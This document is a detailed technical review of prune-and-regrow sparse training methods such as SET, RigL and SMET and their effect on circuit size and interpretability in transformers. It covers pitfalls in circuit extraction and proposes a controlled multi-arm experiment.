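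Gao and colleagues' large ε reduces the first update further. For a gradient of 0.1, a new weight's first update is about 0.08 times the learning rate, compared with 0.5 times for an established weight whose gradient has been steady at 0.1. New weights would therefore start too slowly. However, very sparse models use much higher learning rates, so even a small multiple of the rate can be a large step.

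Annealed top-k avoids the cold start because it keeps m and v for every weight, including absent ones. Prune-and-regrow training could do the same, but it would have to compute every gradient at every step and so lose most of the memory and compute savings that make it attractive. That may be acceptable for an experiment on interpretability.

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, SMET (Sparse Memory-Efficient Training), stores averages only for active weights. It gives each new weight its own step counter, so that Adam's correction works again and the first update is no larger than the learning rate. It also raises the new weight's learning rate from zero to its full value over 10 steps, and multiplies the whole model's learning rate by 1/√d, where d is the density. Gao and colleagues' factor of 1/√L0 scales with sparsity in the same way when the total number of parameters is fixed.

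The following perplexities are for a 350-million-parameter LLaMA trained on 2.6 billion tokens:

| Method | Density 0.5 | Density 0.3 | Density 0.2 | Density 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static mask | 22.90 | 23.55 | 25.40 | 27.44 |
| SET | 24.71 | 26.38 | 27.87 | 28.96 |
| SET with warm-up only | 22.52 | 24.08 | 25.59 | 27.67 |
| SMET, random regrowth | 21.61 | 22.93 | 23.93 | 25.85 |
| RigL | 25.75 | 27.83 | 28.85 | 29.90 |
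| SMET, gradient regrowth | 22.52 | 24.01 | 24.78 | 26.50 |

With warm-up alone, SET beats the static mask only at the highest density. At lower densities, it also needs the higher learning rate, which the static mask didn't get. Raising the learning rate without warm-up helped much less, giving a perplexity of 28.20 at a density of 0.1.

SMET also comes close to dense training across a range of model sizes:

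| Model size | Dense | SMET |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 34.06 | 33.38 |
| 130 million | 25.08 | 25.21 |
| 350 million | 18.80 | 18.90 |
| 1 billion | 15.56 | 15.61 |

Xiao and colleagues took the dense results from an earlier paper. They don't state SMET's density for this comparison, and they kept the embeddings and output layer dense. In separate tests, lowering the density hurt the 130-million-parameter model more than the 1-billion-parameter one.

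A circuit could become scattered if the rest of the network adapts to a disturbance. Suppose a new weight pushes a channel off its usual value. Training can shrink that weight, which leaves the circuit as it was, or adjust other weights to cancel the new weight's effect. If the next update removes the new weight, those adjustments may remain and need to be cancelled too. Recovery would look the same on a loss curve whether training shrank the new weight or adjusted the others.

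### Connections that arrive late

A connection added near the end of training has little time to grow, and the learning rate is usually low by then, so its weight may not reach a useful size. It still takes up part of the connection budget, and other weights may have to perform its part of the computation.

RigL's schedule largely prevents this, because the replaced fraction shrinks and the updates stop early. On ImageNet, the updates stop at step 25,000 of 32,000, and those after step 22,500 replace about 6 percent of the active connections in total. So at least 94 percent of the final connections have had 9,500 steps or more to train. In the RigL paper, Evci and colleagues found that stopping the updates before the end of training slightly improved accuracy.

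Dietrich and colleagues also found that, in BERT, reducing the replacement rate on a cosine schedule worked better than keeping it constant. When they replaced too many connections at each update, pruning removed weights that the previous update had just added, and performance fell. Nowak and colleagues got good results with only a few mask updates in their mostly image-based tests, so stopping the updates early may do little harm to performance.

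Another experiment by Dietrich and colleagues suggests that weights can start training late without harm if enough training remains. They froze a random subset of BERT's weights for the first half of training and released them for the second, then tried the reverse. Both versions ended with about the same loss. But half of that run was more than 375,000 steps, and connections added in RigL's last updates train for far fewer.

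SMET has neither safeguard. Read literally, its published algorithm updates the mask after the last training step if the run length is a multiple of the update interval, which would leave a fifth of the active connections at zero, though the code may handle this differently. Anyone using SMET to study circuits should add a decay and a final period with a fixed mask, and count only the nonzero weights.

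### Does regrowth lead to a different solution?

Regrowth can take a network to a solution that training with a static mask doesn't reach, as RigL did when it escaped from a static solution. In the RigL paper, Evci and colleagues blended the weights of two sparse ResNet-50s, one trained with a static mask and one pruned from a dense network, and found a high loss barrier between them. Curved paths that used only the sparse networks' connections didn't avoid the barrier, but along a path through the full dense space, the loss fell almost steadily from the static solution to the better, pruned one.

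A barrier between two networks doesn't show that they compute differently, because there can also be one between a network and a copy of it with the neurons reordered. It also doesn't show which network has the smaller circuits.

In the later study, Evci and colleagues examined how mask updates help by measuring gradient flow. This is the squared length of the gradient, which approximates how much a small training step will lower the loss. RigL's updates increased gradient flow significantly, mainly in the first half of training, while SET's had much less effect. In a small digit classifier, RigL's updates also created directions along which the loss curves downwards, which might speed up training. If most of the benefit comes early, updates could stop well before the end of training, since late updates would be more likely to disturb finished circuits.

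The same study tests whether sparse networks end up in the same basin, a region where loss stays low along a straight line between any two solutions. These tests cover static masks and lottery tickets, but not regrowth. A lottery ticket is a sparse network retrained from the weights its dense parent had at or near the start of training. On ImageNet, lottery tickets returned to the basin of the original pruned network, and their predictions differed from that network's on 9 percent of images. Networks with the same mask but random starting weights ended in a different basin, and their predictions differed on 20 percent.

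So networks with the same mask can still learn different solutions. Networks pruned separately from different starting weights were equally accurate but gave different predictions for 16 percent of images. A RigL model may therefore differ from an annealed one no more than two annealed models differ from each other, so comparing circuits requires several runs of each method.

### Why a loss spike isn't evidence of scattering

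Loss spikes also occur in ordinary dense training, which involves no regrowth. *SoftSignSGD(S3)* (2025) attributes them to oversized Adam updates of individual parameters, whose effects then spread through the network. Any one parameter rarely gets such an update, but in a model with billions of parameters some probably will. This optimiser fault resembles the cold start and may have no lasting effect on where a computation takes place.

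The loss can also spike while a network is concentrating its work in fewer neurons, which is the opposite of scattering. *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity* (2025) reports that transformers discard some of their MLP neurons in stages during training and retrain the others, and that loss spikes tend to appear at the same time. Training with plain momentum instead of Adam produced neither the spikes nor the sparsity, but the link between the two is only a correlation.

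Starting new weights with Adam averages of zero doesn't always harm the final model either. Dietrich and colleagues also did this, yet their sparse BERT models did better than models with a static mask. At 90 percent sparsity, the largest reached a loss of 2.160, compared with an estimated 2.350 for a dense model that needs the same amount of arithmetic. They updated the mask only 160 times in a run of 10 epochs, so the network had far longer to recover between updates than in Xiao and colleagues' runs.

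Removing the spikes also wouldn't prove that circuits stay compact. Warm-up limits the size of the first updates but doesn't change which units RigL connects, so a repair could still pass through busy units while the loss falls smoothly. Testing this would require extracting the circuit for the same task just before a mask update and again after the loss recovers, then comparing the nodes.

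## Can circuit size be trusted to compare training methods?

Circuit size can be used to rank training methods only if the extraction procedure isn't biased toward one method's models. Experiments from 2026 show several ways this condition can fail. Extraction can find a circuit that the full model doesn't use, and it can make one model's circuits look smaller for reasons unrelated to how that model computes.

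Much of the evidence comes from the Anthropic Fellows Program replication, which trained dense and weight-sparse models on simple stories and extracted circuits for three tasks. In the first, the model picks "he" or "she" to match a name. In the second, a sentence mentions two people, and the model picks "him" or "her" to refer to the first. In the third, it chooses between a full stop and a question mark. Sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model on both pronoun tasks. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The replication counted nodes, whereas Gao and colleagues counted edges, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't come only from having fewer edges to count.

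### Circuits that the model doesn't use

When Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, performance dropped slightly more for larger circuits. This necessity test matters for regrowth because extraction can miss duplicates. If a model runs the same ten-edge computation in two places, either copy is enough, so extraction may report ten edges where the model uses twenty. Ablating the reported copy would reveal the undercount because the other copy would still work.

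*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) applies a similar check to 75 circuits from language models. Ablating the circuit reduced accuracy to zero in 69 cases and to at most 0.44 percent in the other six. Each circuit also did better than 100 random subgraphs with the same number of edges.

However, severe damage from ablating a circuit doesn't show that the circuit is specific to its task. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short formal proofs. They identified nodes that a model used for compound proofs but not for the simple proofs that make them up. In a model with 75 percent of its weights at zero, ablating these nodes cut accuracy on the five compound tasks to between 29.5 and 94 percent, while accuracy on the simple ones stayed at 99.5 percent or higher. Ablating a smaller set of other nodes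 with similar types, layers and selection scores cut compound accuracy below 9 percent and simple accuracy to 41 percent or less. If regrowth routes many tasks through the same few units, its circuits would easily pass a necessity test, because removing those units would impair all of those tasks.

A circuit can also do a task that the full model doesn't do. The replication changed the first pronoun task so that the correct answer was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. Extraction still found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to an accuracy above 95 percent. The ordinary task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, so the nonsense task took only about three times as many nodes.

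A researcher commenting on the replication suggested that this can happen because, in a large network, the optimiser can choose which nodes to ablate so that the effects cancel in just the way the task requires. Gao and colleagues defend mean ablation by arguing that pushing a model into unusual states should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so the method is unlikely to make circuits look too small. The researcher's suggestion weakens this defence, which may hold for ablations chosen at random, because extraction searches for the unusual ablations that help.

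The search may also be easier in some models than in others. If regrowth keeps more neurons alive, the optimiser can select from more parts and might find a smaller circuit even if the model's computation is no simpler. The same doubt applies to the finding that wider models have smaller circuits at the same L0.

Extracted circuits can work differently from the model even on real tasks. For one pronoun circuit, the full model uses an attention head that attends from the last token to the name. The extracted circuit has no query or key nodes, so the head attends equally to every token. It still gets the answer right because its value channels respond strongly to names and barely to anything else. The circuit's size doesn't count anything the model uses to direct its attention, so two training methods could get the same score even if one builds much larger attention circuits. In another circuit,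 a node's value at the last token depended on the first person's gender, although it didn't in the full model.

Chance also affects which circuit the extraction finds. For the task with two people, the author extracted circuits using only sentences that paired a man with a woman. A circuit could choose the right pronoun in these sentences by matching the first person's gender or by taking the opposite of the second person's, but only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model scored 81 percent on same-gender sentences, so it can't have relied on the second rule. Of 100 extraction runs with different random starts, 77 reached the target loss of 0.15, but many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender sentences.

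If a circuit is extracted only once per model, such variation could be mistaken for a difference between training methods. However, all 100 runs used the same tuned settings, which the author notes may have been unlucky. The author concludes that the extraction method is flawed, not that weight-sparse training is. It is still unknown whether sparse models would keep their advantage under a more faithful extraction method.

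### Ablation and normalisation

The replication tested faithfulness with zero ablation, which sets removed nodes to zero, rather than mean ablation, which sets them to their averages. Zero ablation usually gave much smaller circuits. The first pronoun task, for example, needed about 10 nodes with zero ablation and about 100 with mean ablation. Its author later thought that mean ablation might have been more faithful, so the failures above may be less common under Gao and colleagues' procedure. Because the choice of ablation alone can change circuit size tenfold, circuit sizes from studies that use different ablation methods aren't comparable.

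Normalisation can also make an extracted circuit misleadingly small. Suppose ten nodes each add 0.4 to the direction that favours the right answer, for a total of 4, and the final normalisation divides the residual stream by its overall size, also 4. The normalised signal is then 1. If extraction keeps only two of the ten nodes and ablates most of the rest of the network, the total falls to 0.8. But if the size of the stream also falls to 0.8, the normalised signal is still 1, so two nodes appear to have the same effect as ten.

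The author closed this loophole by freezing the divisor at its value in the full model. In the example, the two nodes would then give a signal of only 0.2. Freezing led to much larger circuits at the same loss. On same-gender sentences, it improved the circuits from a 3,072-channel model but worsened those from a 1,024-channel model, so it doesn't fully solve the problem. Freezing might also achieve less in Gao and colleagues' procedure, because the final fit can scale up a weak output. They say it is unclear whether that fit is principled.

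If this loophole shrank every model's circuits by the same factor, it wouldn't affect a ranking. But its effect can differ between models, as Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found with DeiT-III, an image classifier built as a transformer. Zhang removed 70 or 90 percent of its weights after training, retrained it to recover accuracy, and extracted circuits for 100 image classes. To limit amplification, Zhang never let the divisor fall below its value in the full model. The table shows how well the circuits' decisions matched those of their models with and without this limit, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Each pruned model has two versions, retrained in different ways:

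| Model | With the limit | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| 70% of weights removed | 0.79 and 0.78 | 0.64 and 0.66 |
| 90% of weights removed | 0.74 and 0.74 | 0.71 and 0.70 |

Without the limit, the dense model's circuits lose far more fidelity than those of the sparsest models, which makes the sparse circuits look smaller than they should. The same effect could produce a difference in circuit size between a RigL model and an annealed one if ablation shrinks their residual streams by different amounts.

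Ablation also harms some models more than others. When Zhang mean-ablated a random tenth of the nodes, the dense model kept 76 percent of its accuracy, the models at 70 percent sparsity kept 50 to 55 percent, and those at 90 percent sparsity kept 1 or 2 percent. A model that is more easily harmed by ablation may need a larger circuit for that reason alone. In a smaller test on 20 classes, Zhang replaced ablated nodes with their activations on other images instead of averages. With this change, the circuits of one model at 90 percent sparsity were no longer clearly larger than the dense model's.

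### Counting edges or nodes

Zhang's circuits look far simpler after pruning if one counts weights, but slightly more complex if one counts nodes. At 70 and 90 percent sparsity, they contained about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as the dense model's circuits. They included 15.6 to 15.9 percent of all nodes, compared with 15.0 percent in the dense model. Pruning had removed weights throughout the model, and the circuits' share of the remaining weights did not fall.

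Zhang compared node counts after cutting each circuit down to the smallest size that matched its model with the same fidelity. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) also holds fidelity fixed when comparing circuits in language models. Otherwise, a circuit can be smaller just because it imitates its model less accurately.

Zhang's result doesn't contradict the finding that weight-sparse language models have smaller circuits, because those models were sparse for much of their training. Zhang suggests that a model trained this way can learn a computation suited to sparsity, whereas pruning after training only removes weights from a computation that a dense model has already learned.

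Models trained to the same L0 by annealing and by RigL would have the same number of nonzero weights, which removes most of the bias in edge counts. Some bias could remain because RigL tends to concentrate connections on fewer neurons. A circuit that runs through those neurons can have more edges for the same number of nodes, so RigL could do worse than annealing on edge count even if it does equally well on node count.

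### The ranking can depend on the target

Sheng and Fu's proof experiments show that the choice of circuit can change which training method appears to give the smallest one. They compared three starting points for the same reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers: models first trained on simple proofs, on compound proofs, or on a curriculum that included both. One type of circuit, the core circuit, keeps the nodes that best preserve the model's exact answers. The other is the smallest circuit tested that stays within a loss limit, and it also includes the nodes that read and route information. The order by share of nodes was the same for both training distributions they tested:

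| Circuit | Largest | Middle | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core circuit | Simple | Compound | Curriculum |
| Loss limit of 0.04 | Curriculum | Simple | Compound |
| Loss limits of 0.08 to 0.20 | Simple | Curriculum | Compound |

Curriculum training gives the smallest core circuits, but the largest circuits at the strictest loss limit. Failed extractions may explain part of this reversal. Only 30 percent of circuits met the limit of 0.04, while 76 percent met the limit of 0.20. When no tested circuit met the limit, Sheng and Fu used the one with the lowest loss, so some of the sizes belong to circuits that missed the limit. Comparing RigL and annealing at a single loss limit could be misleading in the same way, especially if one method's models miss the limit more often.

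Smaller decisions can still reverse a close result. Sheng and Fu tried counting an attention head's query and key as one node and as two. At a loss limit of 0.12, the choice changed the result of one of ten comparisons between sparsity levels. Gao and colleagues counted queries and keys separately but later thought they should have tied them together.

Tuning can also favour one method. Gao and colleagues ran 256 extraction attempts for each model and task, and the results were poor at first but improved dramatically by the end. If the starting settings were developed on annealed models, RigL models might need more attempts to reach their smallest circuits. The order of examples can matter too. On 20 classes, Zhang found that one pruned model's circuits used a larger share of all nodes than the dense model's, by 1.46 percentage points when the training images were shuffled and by 6.1 points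 when they were sorted by class.

### Do two models share a circuit?

Two models can have circuits of the same size that use completely different parts of the network. Researchers might measure how much the circuits overlap to see whether regrowth changes which parts a model uses, but that measure also has problems.

Sheng and Fu compared a dense model with one at 75 percent sparsity. For each, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the circuit. They measured overlap as the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The overlap was 0.666 on examples that both models solved, about what eight shared heads out of ten would give. But many heads were tied, and the code ranked tied heads by their order in the model, which favoured the same heads in both lists. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.028, or about half a shared head on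 average. On examples that the models nearly solved, it fell from 0.554 to 0.027.

They also grouped connections by layer, component type and role, and compared the groups between the simple and compound tasks. The overlap was 0.163 on solved examples and 0.142 on near misses, close to the 0.155 and 0.137 expected from a random draw that favoured high-scoring groups.

High overlap can be uninformative as well. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same model, the top ten groups overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. Random choice would give 0.75 to 0.77 for the sparse model, because it had few groups to choose from, but only about 0.60 for the dense model. An overlap of 0.8 between an annealed model and a RigL model could therefore be strong evidence that their circuits are similar or almost no evidence, depending on the overlap expected from random choice.

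### Scoring one weight at a time

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test each weight without extracting a circuit. For each weight, they show a language model the text around the positions that account for 90 percent of the change in predictions, and the model writes up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. A rule might be that the current token is "import" or "from".

To score a rule, they remove the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. Let L₀ be the loss of the full model, L₁ the loss with the weight removed everywhere, and L_rule the loss with it restored only where the rule applies. Then

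recovery = 1 − (L_rule − L₀) / (L₁ − L₀).

They calculate the inverse the same way, but restore the weight only where the rule doesn't apply. A rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of all positions.

Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it only where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, a recovery of 0.9. Restoring it only at the other positions lowers the loss to 2.3408, an inverse of 0.2. The score is 0.8, so the weight passes. A rule that picked positions at random would score roughly the share of positions it covered, which can't exceed 0.5.

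The pass rate depends heavily on how strictly they test the rules. The robust rate counts a weight only if its average score across ten fresh samples of text is reliably high:

| Model | Text used to write the rule | One fresh sample | Robust rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
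| Dense, Pythia-70m | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

According to the paper's abstract, 12 to 31 percent of weights in the sparse models have a short description. That range matches none of these columns, nor does it match the rate for weights with large effects, which the paper gives as up to 20 to 30 percent. It may come from an earlier version of the analysis. The robust rates are safer to use because they exclude rules that happened to work on only one sample.

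These rates also depend on which language model writes the rules. Switching the language model shifted the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A RigL model and an annealed model could therefore get different rates only because different language models wrote their rules.

The rules also favour weights that respond to nearby tokens. One weight in the string-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could use only the current token, and 0.83 when they could also use tokens up to eight positions back. A training method that produces more long-range computations could therefore score lower even if its circuits were no harder to understand.

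This measure could also miss the scattering that regrowth might cause. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron that detects numbers and found separate rules for its nine input weights, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. If regrowth spread a computation over many weights, each with a clear rule, the pass rate would stay high while the circuit grew. The measure also identifies when a weight matters but not what it computes. The published rates cover only MLP weights, so they would miss any scattering across attention layers.

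### Smaller circuits with more complicated nodes

A circuit with few nodes can still be hard to explain if each node carries a lot of information. For a node that is either on or off, the explanation only has to cover when it is on. If a node's exact value matters, the explanation must cover that too. In the bracket-counting circuit, for example, some nodes take three values, for text outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

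Gao and colleagues tested this by allowing every node in a circuit only two values. For each node, they chose the two values and a threshold halfway between them. They then gradually replaced the node's usual output with a switch between the two values and measured how much the task loss rose. All the circuits started at the same task loss.

Lowering L0 with the total number of parameters fixed makes circuits smaller but generally made this test harder to pass. Widening the model at the same L0 generally made it easier. The results were very noisy, but they suggest that when a model has fewer connections, each node may have to carry more information in its exact value.

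RigL could produce the same trade-off at a fixed L0. If it concentrates connections on a few neurons, each of those neurons may combine many inputs into a finely graded value. A RigL-trained model's circuits could then have fewer nodes than an annealed model's but take longer to explain.

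## Has anyone compared the two directly, and what would a fair test need?

No study published by early December 2026 appears to have trained a transformer with a prune-and-regrow method such as SET or RigL and then measured its circuits or the interpretability of its neurons. In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues describe only the annealed form of weight-sparse training. The nearest evidence comes from small classifiers, pruned image networks and a language model with sparse activations.

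### The nearest evidence

Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, trained small dense classifiers and then split each neuron into two or more that divided its inputs among them, keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. In one task, the right answer depended on eight separate groups of four inputs. A dense network with 8 neurons reached 78.7 percent accuracy. Splitting its neurons at random raised accuracy to 88.7 percent, and splitting them so that each group's inputs stayed together raised it to 99.4 percent. The two split networks had the same width and number of connections, so the gap between them comes from where the connections went.

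Kong and colleagues also measured the share of edges used by two or more input groups. Splits that kept the groups together generally had a lower share than dense networks, but all of those masks were fixed. In a separate experiment on image features, they let the mask change much as SET does, removing the smallest weights and activating random ones. With the best rewiring settings, accuracy improved over a fixed random split by 4.5 percent in networks that began with 4 neurons, 1.9 percent with 8 and 0.5 percent with 16. They give no edge-sharing figures for these rewired networks. Because the networks began dense, the experiment is closer to annealing followed by regrowth than to SET.

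*Concept-Monitor* (2023) tracked an image network through repeated rounds of pruning, each of which reset the surviving weights to their initial values. The number of interpretable neurons rose despite these resets. The paper suggests that pruning removed harmful connections, which left some neurons responding to simple concepts such as colours before any further training. Frankle and Bau found no such increase with a similar procedure, and neither study regrew pruned connections.

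Korznikov and colleagues used a method a little like regrowth in a language model, giving new random weights every 1,000 steps to neurons that almost never fired. They scored a neuron's interpretability by having a language model describe the contexts that activated it most, then use the description to tell active contexts from inactive ones. Accuracy was 0.866 for the model with sparse activations, 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.667 for a dense model of the same width. But the sparse-activation model's weights were dense, and the paper has no comparison with a model trained without the resets, so their effect is unknown.

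### Six ways to train the model

A direct test would need six arms:

1. A static random mask.
2. Annealed top-k training, as Gao and colleagues use it.
3. Annealed top-k training with the mask frozen when annealing ends.
4. SET.
5. RigL.
6. Annealing followed by regrowth, with protection for new connections.

Comparing only RigL with annealed top-k would confuse the effect of a dense start with that of churn. Five of the arms fit into a table that separates them:

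| | Mask fixed once sparse | Connections keep moving |
|---|---|---|
| Random sparse start | Static mask | SET, RigL |
| Dense start | Annealed, then frozen | Annealed, then regrowth |

Comparing the arms in the bottom row isolates the effect of churn, because both have the same dense start and differ only in what happens after annealing. Comparing those in the left column isolates the effect of the dense start. The full table would also show whether the two effects depend on each other. For example, regrowth might help a random mask a lot but an annealed mask very little, since the annealed mask already reflects the data.

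Ordinary annealed top-k falls between the two cells in the bottom row. If it has almost no churn after annealing, it should behave like the frozen arm, and later experiments could drop one of them.

All three annealed arms should branch from the same checkpoint at the end of annealing. They then start with the same weights and mask, so chance differences from earlier in training can't favour one of them. Branching also saves compute: if annealing takes half the run, the three arms together use as much compute as two complete runs instead of three.

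Zhang's experiment with pruned image classifiers shows why the frozen branch matters. Besides the original dense model and a pruned and fine-tuned model, Zhang tested a dense model that was fine-tuned but not pruned. Fine-tuning alone enlarged circuits by 0.24 percentage points of all nodes, and pruning added another 0.58 points. Continued training could likewise change circuit size in the regrowth branch, even if moving connections had no effect.

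The dense start provides both a mask and trained weights. One extra run could separate their effects by using the mask from the frozen arm and training the network from new random weights.

The sixth arm protects new connections by giving them an optimiser warm-up and exempting them from pruning until they have had time to grow. If SET and RigL lack this protection, the sixth arm could outperform them for that reason alone. The main comparison should therefore protect new connections in all three arms, with the original versions of SET and RigL as side runs. The sixth arm should also use the same growth rule as the arm it is compared with, random for SET and gradient-based for RigL.

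### What to hold equal

A fair test needs to match the density of each layer as well as total L0, because the same number of connections can be spread differently across layers. When Evci and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with RigL at 95 percent sparsity, accuracy was 67.5 percent with uniform sparsity and 69.7 percent with a rule that makes some layers denser than others. Both runs used RigL, so regrowth doesn't explain the gap. Gao and colleagues give every matrix the same density, so the other arms should too, including in the embeddings and output weights, which Xiao and colleagues left dense.

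The arms should also match in width, activation sparsity, head size, training data and data order, and in smaller features that affect circuits, such as attention sinks. Gao and colleagues found that these sinks, which let a head attend to nothing in particular, gave cleaner attention circuits with little effect on loss. Their minimum of four connections per neuron is best left out of every arm, since it would hide differences in how many neurons die.

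A fair test needs new runs of the annealed models. Gao and colleagues warn that numbers from their different plots are hard to compare because they ran many experiments at different times with slightly different settings. Comparing a RigL model's circuits with their published circuit sizes would have the same problem.

However, the arms shouldn't share every training setting. Under Gao and colleagues' schedule, a model that starts at 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 would get the full 32-fold increase in learning rate as soon as its warm-up ended, while an annealed model gets it only when annealing ends. The best base rate could therefore differ between arms. A fairer test would give each arm the same number of tuning runs and choose settings by pretraining loss, because choosing them by circuit size would risk fitting them to the 20 tasks. SET and RigL also have an update interval, a replacement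 fraction and a stopping time to tune, and the runs used to tune these should count toward the same total.

Equal tuning won't produce equal losses, so circuit sizes need comparing along the capability-interpretability frontier. Suppose three models gave these results (the numbers are invented):

| Model | L0 | Pretraining loss | Circuit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annealed | 1 million | 1.30 | 120 |
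| Annealed | 2 million | 1.25 | 160 |
| RigL | 2 million | 1.30 | 130 |

Annealing is better than RigL at equal loss. An annealed model with the same loss as RigL needs only 1 million weights and has circuits of 120 edges, compared with RigL's 130. RigL's circuits appear smaller at equal L0, where the annealed model's have 160 edges, but RigL's loss is also higher there. Training RigL for longer until its loss matches wouldn't make the comparison fair, because extra tokens tend to enlarge circuits. A fair test would train models with each method on the same tokens at several values of L0, plot circuit size against loss, and compare the curves where their losses overlap.

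Another reason to test several densities is that a ranking at one density may not hold at 1 nonzero weight in 1,000. On ImageNet, RigL's lead over a static mask grew from 4.0 percentage points at 80 percent sparsity to 8.0 at 95 percent and 9.6 at 96.5 percent. Without longer training, RigL also beat gradual pruning at 95 and 96.5 percent sparsity, but not at 80 or 90 percent.

### How seeds can erase a difference

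Here are invented edge counts for one annealed model and one RigL model with the same pretraining loss:

| Task | Annealed | RigL |
|---|---|---|
| Close a string | 10 | 10 |
| Tell a set from a string | 40 | 25 |
| Close a nested list | 90 | 100 |
| Copy a name in a class definition | 360 | 250 |

The geometric means are

(10 × 40 × 90 × 360)^(1/4) = 60 for the annealed model, and

(10 × 25 × 100 × 250)^(1/4) = 50 for RigL.

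The annealed model's circuits are 1.2 times as large. Ordinary averages would give 125 and 96, a ratio of 1.3, mostly because of the largest task.

Now suppose two more training seeds per method give scores of 45 and 56 for annealing, and 64 and 48 for RigL. Across all three seeds, the difference almost disappears, with geometric means of 53.3 for annealing and 53.6 for RigL.

In this example, scores vary by about 15 percent between seeds of the same method. Detecting a true ratio of 1.2 with 80 percent probability at the usual 5 percent significance level would then take about 12 seeds per method, and detecting a ratio of 1.5 would take about 4. Comparing branches that share a checkpoint may take fewer seeds, since part of the variation cancels.

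Extraction adds its own variation. With a training seeds and b extractions per model, the variance of a method's average log score is

σ_t²/a + σ_e²/(a·b),

where σ_t is the spread between training seeds and σ_e the spread between extractions. If σ_t is 0.15 and σ_e is 0.3, three models with ten extractions each give a variance of 0.0105. Ten models with three extractions each give half that, from the same 30 extractions. A few extraction seeds per model are necessary to measure σ_e, but beyond that it is better to train more models. The score should be an average over extraction seeds rather than the smallest circuit, because the smallest tends to shrink with every extra attempt.

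Published work has used fewer seeds than this. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* used three training seeds at each of five sparsity levels. When Sheng and Fu resampled the 15 seed-sparsity combinations, the ranking of one pair of training conditions by circuit size reversed in 23 percent of resamples.

### What to measure

Each run should log mask churn, the age of surviving connections, and the number of dead neurons, counting those without a path to the output separately from those that never fire. Korznikov and colleagues count a neuron as dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million validation tokens, which would work for the second group. If regrowth helps by reviving neurons, the runs with the largest drop in dead neurons should also have the largest improvement in circuit size.

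Extraction has known failures, so a fair test should check faithfulness in more than one way. It should use the same ablation method and the same limit on normalisation in every arm, and report how often extraction misses its target loss in each. A stricter check replaces each ablated node with values it has on other text, instead of its average. Gao and colleagues found this check much harder to satisfy in early tests. Ablating only the circuit, with the rest of the model left intact, would reveal any duplicates of it elsewhere in the model.

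Zhang offers a way to test whether mask updates damage circuits. After pruning 70 percent of a classifier's weights without retraining, Zhang restored some of the removed weights inside one class's original circuit. This undid most of the damage to that class, while restoring the same number of weights elsewhere helped far less. The same test could be run after a RigL update. If the update broke a circuit, restoring the connections it removed from that circuit should restore performance. If this works immediately after the update but not several hundred steps later, the rest of the network has probably adapted around the damage, as the scattering hypothesis predicts.

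For individual weights, the robust rate from Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim is the natural measure, but it can't detect small differences. Their sparse simple-stories model scored 9.6 percent, with a standard error of 1.1 points. If two models were each measured with that precision, their rates would have to differ by about 3 points to distinguish the gap from sampling error. A fair test should also compare weights of similar importance. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the high-impact weights passed, while the smallest effects were too close to measurement noise to be strong evidence. The weights RigL adds late in training might have tiny effects and lower its overall rate, even if its important weights were just as readable.

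### What each hypothesis predicts

The table compares regrowth with a fixed mask from the same kind of start, at equal pretraining loss:

| Measure | Regrowth finds better connections | Regrowth scatters computations | Only the dense start matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit size | Smaller | Larger | Same with or without regrowth; dense and sparse starts differ |
| Faithfulness | Same or better | Worse if extraction misses duplicate paths | No effect of regrowth |
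| Per-weight interpretability | Higher, especially for important weights | Lower if weights serve several tasks; unchanged if each keeps one small job | No effect of regrowth |
| More churn | Circuits shrink, up to a point | Circuits keep growing | No effect |
| Later stopping | Little harm, perhaps some benefit | Larger circuits | No effect |

Smaller circuits would count in favour of regrowth only if they were at least as faithful, since extra live neurons can make extraction easier.

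Researchers could test different levels of churn by replacing 0, 5, 10, 20 or 30 percent of the connections at each update. If the first two hypotheses are both partly right, circuit size would first fall and then rise as churn increased.

The effect of when mask updates stop is harder to interpret, because later updates also leave the final mask less time to train. A better test would compare two runs with the same number of updates, one with early updates and the other with late ones, and then train both with a fixed mask for the same final period. If the late run had larger circuits, the timing would be the likely cause. But the early run's mask would have been settled for longer, so the gap might still partly reflect the age of its connections, and the log should record that age.

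### Code, models and cost

Most of the software exists. Xiao and colleagues have published code for prune-and-regrow training of language models, including the optimiser warm-up. The independent replication of Gao and colleagues' work includes code for annealed training and for extracting and viewing circuits. Its author found that training ran about three times as fast as with the original code. Someone would still have to put all six arms into one program, so that differences between the two codebases aren't mistaken for differences between the methods.

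Researchers can use the weights and circuits released by Gao and colleagues to check their extraction code before any training. One of the models, OpenAI's *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, is especially easy to run because it loads through a standard library, and its licence permits reuse. The bracket-counting and variable-type circuits come from this model, so researchers can test a new extraction program against circuits already studied by hand.

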